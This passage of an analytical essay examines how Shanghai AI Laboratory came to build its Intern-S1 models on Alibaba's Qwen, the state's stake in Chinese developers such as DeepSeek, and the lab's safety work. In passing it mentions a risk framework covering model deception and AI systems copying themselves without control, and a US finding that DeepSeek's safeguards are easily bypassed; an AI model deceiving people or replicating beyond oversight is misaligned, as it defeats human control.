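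This explains the extra training but not the choice of base, and the report's description of the model's design names Qwen3 without saying why. The obvious reason is size. Qwen3-235B was free to use and more than ten times as large as any open InternLM. To train a comparable model from scratch, the lab would have had to repeat Alibaba's general training before it could start the scientific training.

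But size can't explain why the lab built Intern-S1-mini on Qwen3-8B, since it had released its own model of the same size, InternLM3-8B, seven months earlier. It may have considered Qwen3 the better model, or it may have wanted to build both versions of Intern-S1 on Qwen3 so that it could use the same data and software for them.

The lab does not seem to have run out of computing power either. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters used for each token multiplied by the number of tokens. InternLM3 had 8 billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens. The language part of Intern-S1, which started from a Qwen model, uses about 22 billion parameters for each token and trained on 5 trillion more tokens. By this estimate, the extra training took over three times as much computation as all of InternLM3's pretraining, so the lab could evidently still carry out large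 training runs when it chose to build on Qwen.

### Lost independence or division of labour?

The lab tested Intern-S1 against Qwen3-235B itself, which gives some idea of what its work added.

| Test | Qwen3-235B | Intern-S1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 81.5 | 86.0 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 75.8 | 83.4 |
| SmolInstruct (small molecules) | 28.7 | 51.0 |
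| MatBench (materials) | 52.1 | 75.0 |

The gains were largest in the fields the lab trained for, and general ability did not suffer. This would be a sensible division of labour, with Alibaba paying for a general model and a public research institute adding the science that a company has less reason to fund. Intern-S1's advantage over general models was not always large, however. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a general model, scored 48.1 on SmolInstruct in the same comparison and beat Intern-S1 on a test about proteins, by 66.7 to 63.1.

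The lab has since tried adding knowledge without changing the base model. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a separate 4B "memory" for biology that runs alongside the 397B model. Both predict the next token, and a router sets the weight of each prediction. The memory raised the average score on a set of biology tasks from 56.9 to 60.3. If this works in other fields, the lab could attract scientists with the add-on and worry less about who made the base model.

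There is also a strong case that the lab has lost independence. It has released no new InternLM language model since January 2025, and its main models now depend on which models Alibaba and Zhipu decide to release openly. The lab can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but a base model quickly becomes outdated. By the time Atria Dawn appeared, Zhipu had moved on to GLM-5.3. In the Atria developers' own tests, GLM-5.3 beat their model on six of the 15 benchmarks with scores for both, including Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, by 85.4 to 78.3.

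Skywork, another Chinese developer, also stopped pretraining its own models, according to Interconnects. Skywork built one of its reasoning models on InternVL3, which uses Qwen2.5.

Division of labour seems the better explanation for the lab's decision. The lab kept training at scale, made measurable additions to the base models it used, and changed suppliers when another base suited it. But the decision made it less independent, and because it has few users of its own, it has little influence over what those suppliers release next.

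## How far is China's open-weight AI a state project?

InternLM is a state project in the sense that a public research institute made it. Qwen and DeepSeek, which overtook it, came from private companies. The state helped those companies mostly indirectly, such as by educating engineers and paying for research and computing centres. The state began buying shares in DeepSeek only in 2026, more than a year after the company became famous.

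### The lab as an institution

Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled the lab in July 2020 at the city's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to the reporter He Wei (2020) in *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*. At the same ceremony, investors signed deals worth more than 30 billion yuan for investment funds and industrial projects, so the figure is not a measure of the lab's budget.

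Shanghai AI Laboratory describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute". Such institutes, often called new R&D institutes in English, are independent research bodies with more freedom over hiring and outside money than China's older state academies. The term is a policy category that covers several legal forms. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission has registered 36 in the city, assesses their performance, and promises long-term funding to those that take on strategic tasks. The lab is very likely one of these, but it isn't clear how much money it receives.

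The lab also helps hand out public money. In April 2025 it and the city invited bids for basic research on large models, in the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于发布 2025 年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025). The topics included robots that teach themselves new skills and models that keep improving as conditions change. The grants were small, at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) per project, but a company would not normally have a say in who gets them.

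However, the lab had ties to private business and a university through its senior staff. When it made the first InternLM with SenseTime in 2023, its director was SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, who held the post until he died that December, according to SenseTime's *Passing Away of Prof. Tang Xiao’ou* (2023). SenseTime told its investors that Lin Dahua, who helped plan the company's research, had been a leading scientist at the lab since November 2021. Lin also taught at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and directed an AI institute that the university had founded with the lab.

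Zhou Bowen has run the lab since July 2024. He was previously chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then head of AI research at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. *Profile*, a short comment on the lab from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, describes him as a believer in artificial general intelligence who wants a larger share of AI spending to go to safety.

### What the lab does that a company need not

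The lab's public work includes the OpenCompass tests, free software for training and running models, and scientific models. Companies also share tools, but they eventually need to earn something from them.

Work on Chinese chips is a weaker example. The Shanghai Municipal Government says Intern-S1-Pro is designed to work with Chinese computing technology throughout, but doesn't say the lab trained the model on Chinese chips. Companies are doing similar work, partly because American export controls limit their access to the best foreign chips. DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei chips, and Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on them.

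The lab stands out more in standards and safety. MERICS says the lab leads work on Chinese standards for language models, and Lin chaired a working group on them. Its researchers have also published safety tests. SALAD-Bench checks, among other things, whether a model will produce toxic content or help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. FLAMES tests whether a model's answers in Chinese fit human values.

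*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 report on possible Chinese equivalents of the British and American AI safety institutes, put the lab among the five most promising candidates. But it also found that the lab's main aims were to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, and that safety was not its stated focus.

In July 2025 the lab published its most ambitious safety project, a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. For each kind of risk, the framework sets a "red line" that no model should cross and warning signs that should appear before a model reaches it. The risks include help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception by the model, and models that copy themselves or do AI research without control. Concordia AI's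 *Special Edition* (2025) connects the framework to Zhou's "45-degree law", the principle that safety should improve in proportion to ability.

The lab then applied the framework to 18 leading models and reported that none crossed a red line (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). This is a real contribution, though the framework is voluntary and the lab that wrote it also builds models.

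In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection from the Asia Society, an American institution, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) think the lab may be the most technically capable evaluator of advanced models in China. They argue that training large models taught its staff things that outside testers can't easily learn. They also point out a conflict of interest, because the lab makes models, takes government support, does commercial work and might one day judge its competitors. They found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions.

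Official support for this work may also be limited. China presents a network of institutions as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed this network mainly to take part in international discussions. China's leaders were more immediately concerned with economic growth. Still, Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese companies generally treat safety as a matter of obeying rules, so the lab is probably doing research that would otherwise get little attention.

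### State ties of the six developers

| Developer | Ownership and funding | Other ties to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Public institute | Runs research grants with the city |
| Zhipu | Investors include large technology companies and state entities | Began at Tsinghua, a public university |
| DeepSeek | Founder's hedge fund until 2026; named state investors now hold roughly 3–4% | Many local governments use its models |
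| Alibaba | Publicly traded company | Markets its models to governments |
| Baichuan | Venture investors | Less well documented |
| 01.AI | Venture investors and Alibaba | Less well documented |

The entry on Zhipu comes from Meinhardt and colleagues, who list Baichuan and 01.AI as start-ups without describing their shareholders. A small state holding in either would not be unusual. Government-linked investors made fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data in Fortune (2026).

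DeepSeek is the hardest case to classify. Meinhardt and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that it had succeeded with "limited — if any — direct state support". Its money came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Seven months later, Graylin and colleagues called DeepSeek "partially state-owned". Both descriptions are accurate, because DeepSeek took its first outside investment between the two assessments.

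Fortune relayed reports in May 2026 that the state's main chip fund would lead the investment in DeepSeek. The company register instead showed a different state fund, for the AI industry, holding only about 0.28% of the company, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The other new investors held about 8.5% through a partnership, in which Tencent, the internet company, had the largest share. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) gives a valuation of about 351 billion yuan, which would make the state fund's holding worth roughly 1 billion yuan.

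The state fund got better terms than its small stake would suggest. It invested directly and kept its votes, while the partnership's members had no voting rights and could not sell for five years (The Decoder, *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, 2026). The fund's 0.28% stake is too small to outvote other shareholders, but it formally makes the state a shareholder.

A second round that autumn brought in more state money. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) named several of them from registration records. The state-owned telecoms company China Mobile and a unit of Citic Securities, a brokerage in a state-owned group, each put in about 7.7% of the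 money. The vehicle for this round owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, so each of the two holds about 1.3% of the company. Together with China Telecom's smaller share and the AI fund's original stake, their holdings come to roughly 3 or 4%. Other state money may have entered through private funds.

DeepSeek is therefore a mostly private company with some state shareholders, and its contrast with InternLM is weaker than it was in 2025. But the state investment can't explain DeepSeek's rise, because V3 and R1 came out more than a year earlier. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted attention, and by March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies had adopted DeepSeek's models. The state seems to have moved closer to DeepSeek after it succeeded. Meinhardt and colleagues mention one disadvantage for the company, the reported travel restrictions on some of its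 executives.

Graylin and colleagues found that central and local governments both wanted shares in start-ups, but that companies hoping to expand abroad often resisted because state owners could put off foreign customers.

### How Western analysts read the state's part

MERICS, writing around the turn of 2025, gave the state labs the largest role. It said that big technology companies drive AI in the United States, while in China state-backed labs like InternLM's were "frontrunners in advanced AI development". It cited their excellent resources and success in attracting top researchers. InternLM's results partly fit that description, since InternLM3 matched a Qwen model of its size after training on far less text.

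But the lab did not become a leading developer despite its good researchers and resources, and by July 2025 it was building its flagship model on Qwen. MERICS was more convincing about governance, where the lab has since produced the risk framework. State labs also matter in computing. MERICS writes elsewhere that Peng Cheng Lab, a provincial government lab, leads a project to link computing centres across China.

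Meinhardt and colleagues, in their brief for Stanford's AI institute and its DigiChina project, describe the state's role as large but mostly indirect. They trace official support for open source to the national AI plan of 2017. A more recent policy encourages universities to count open-source work, alongside publications, when they judge researchers. Years of spending on education and research produced the engineers that companies now hire, and the state helped build computing centres. Drawing partly on a 2025 RAND paper about China's AI industrial policy, they conclude that the government mainly created good conditions for open models and seldom subsidised their developers directly. Some local governments, however, have begun to do so.

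This account is hard to disprove, because almost any public spending could count as creating good conditions. It also never mentions the Shanghai lab, although InternLM is a clear case of the state paying for open models directly. The four model families it profiles all come from companies, and its example of a research lab is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

Adding InternLM would complicate their account, but I doubt it would overturn it.

 

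The lab's models had far fewer users than Qwen's, but even Qwen's developers found the lab's testing software useful. This suggests that the lab has done more for Chinese AI by supporting other developers than by competing with them.

Since 2023, developers in China have had to register AI models with regulators before offering them to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab tested the idea of a state-led race by analysing more than 6,000 registration records, up to November 2025. Qian found that private companies dominated both the development and the use of models throughout. State bodies became more active but remained secondary, and most built narrow tools, such as a civil engineering model from Tongji University. Qian names the Shanghai lab as one of the exceptions that build general-purpose AI.

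The records don't show how important each model is. All of DeepSeek's versions share one entry, which counts the same as the civil engineering model. The registry also leaves out military research and systems that companies use only internally. A company counts as private even if the state owns part of it, as it now does with DeepSeek.

Qian finds that local governments compete to attract developers. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its top reward for registering a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offers 50 million yuan for some large models. Such rewards probably inflate the number of registrations, as Qian warns. They could matter a lot to a small start-up, but Hangzhou's is about a thousandth of the roughly 50 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in its first outside round.

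American security officials have been more interested in what the models might do than in who paid for them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues report that CAISI found them on average 12 times more susceptible than comparable American models to attacks that bypass their safeguards. They add that Chinese content rules shape how developers train their models, which could spread Chinese censorship abroad.

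Weak safeguards are a good reason for caution but poor evidence of state control, because a company that spent little on safety would produce the same result. CAISI also belongs to a government competing with China, although that doesn't make its measurements wrong. Meinhardt and colleagues know of no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. The content rules are better evidence of state influence. They apply to private and public developers alike, so Qwen and InternLM differ very little on this point.

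### Will the best Chinese models stay open?

Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in July 2026, in his first speech to the Shanghai conference. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that many newspapers read too much into the phrase when they took it as a promise that Chinese models would remain free to download. It is a four-character slogan from 2017 that officials have also used for data sets, cloud computing and chip designs, so China could keep using it while withholding its best models.

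Kristy Loke, a contributor to the Asia Society collection, sees a deeper commitment. She thinks American export controls showed China's leaders the value of sharing technology widely, and DeepSeek's success confirmed it. But she too says that releasing model weights is almost irrelevant. On both readings, Xi did not promise to keep any particular model open.

Alibaba's behaviour suggests that both money and politics matter. It kept the weights of Qwen3.7 private, then announced on 19 July, days after Xi's speech, that Qwen3.8 would be open. According to The Strategist, the speech was the likely reason. If so, the state influenced a company it does not own. Yet an official statement from the same conference said governments should respect companies' choices about intellectual property, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, still keeps its main image and video models closed.

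The cost of training is a strong reason to close models. Moonshot staff told a writer for The Strategist that their researchers preferred open releases, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. Security is another reason. Reuters reported in July that officials had met AI companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most capable models. But the heads of Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no government pressure to close their weights. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the labs may not have known about the plans, that officials may disagree, or that the restrictions may be narrower than a general ban.

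In *China's Mythos Moment*, Zhang expects the real test to come when a Chinese developer matches Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed the White House. In June, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie predicted this would happen before the end of 2026. He had written a year earlier that China should use open and closed models as "two legs", partly to protect national security.

In September 2026, TNW reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the accusation is right, some of the companies' progress came from American models, and Chinese state support explains less of it.

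The lab has a lot at stake in these disputes because it now builds on other developers' models. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, it plans to keep releasing its own work openly and to allow free commercial use. But if Alibaba and Zhipu closed their best models, the lab might have to negotiate for access or return to training its own from scratch.
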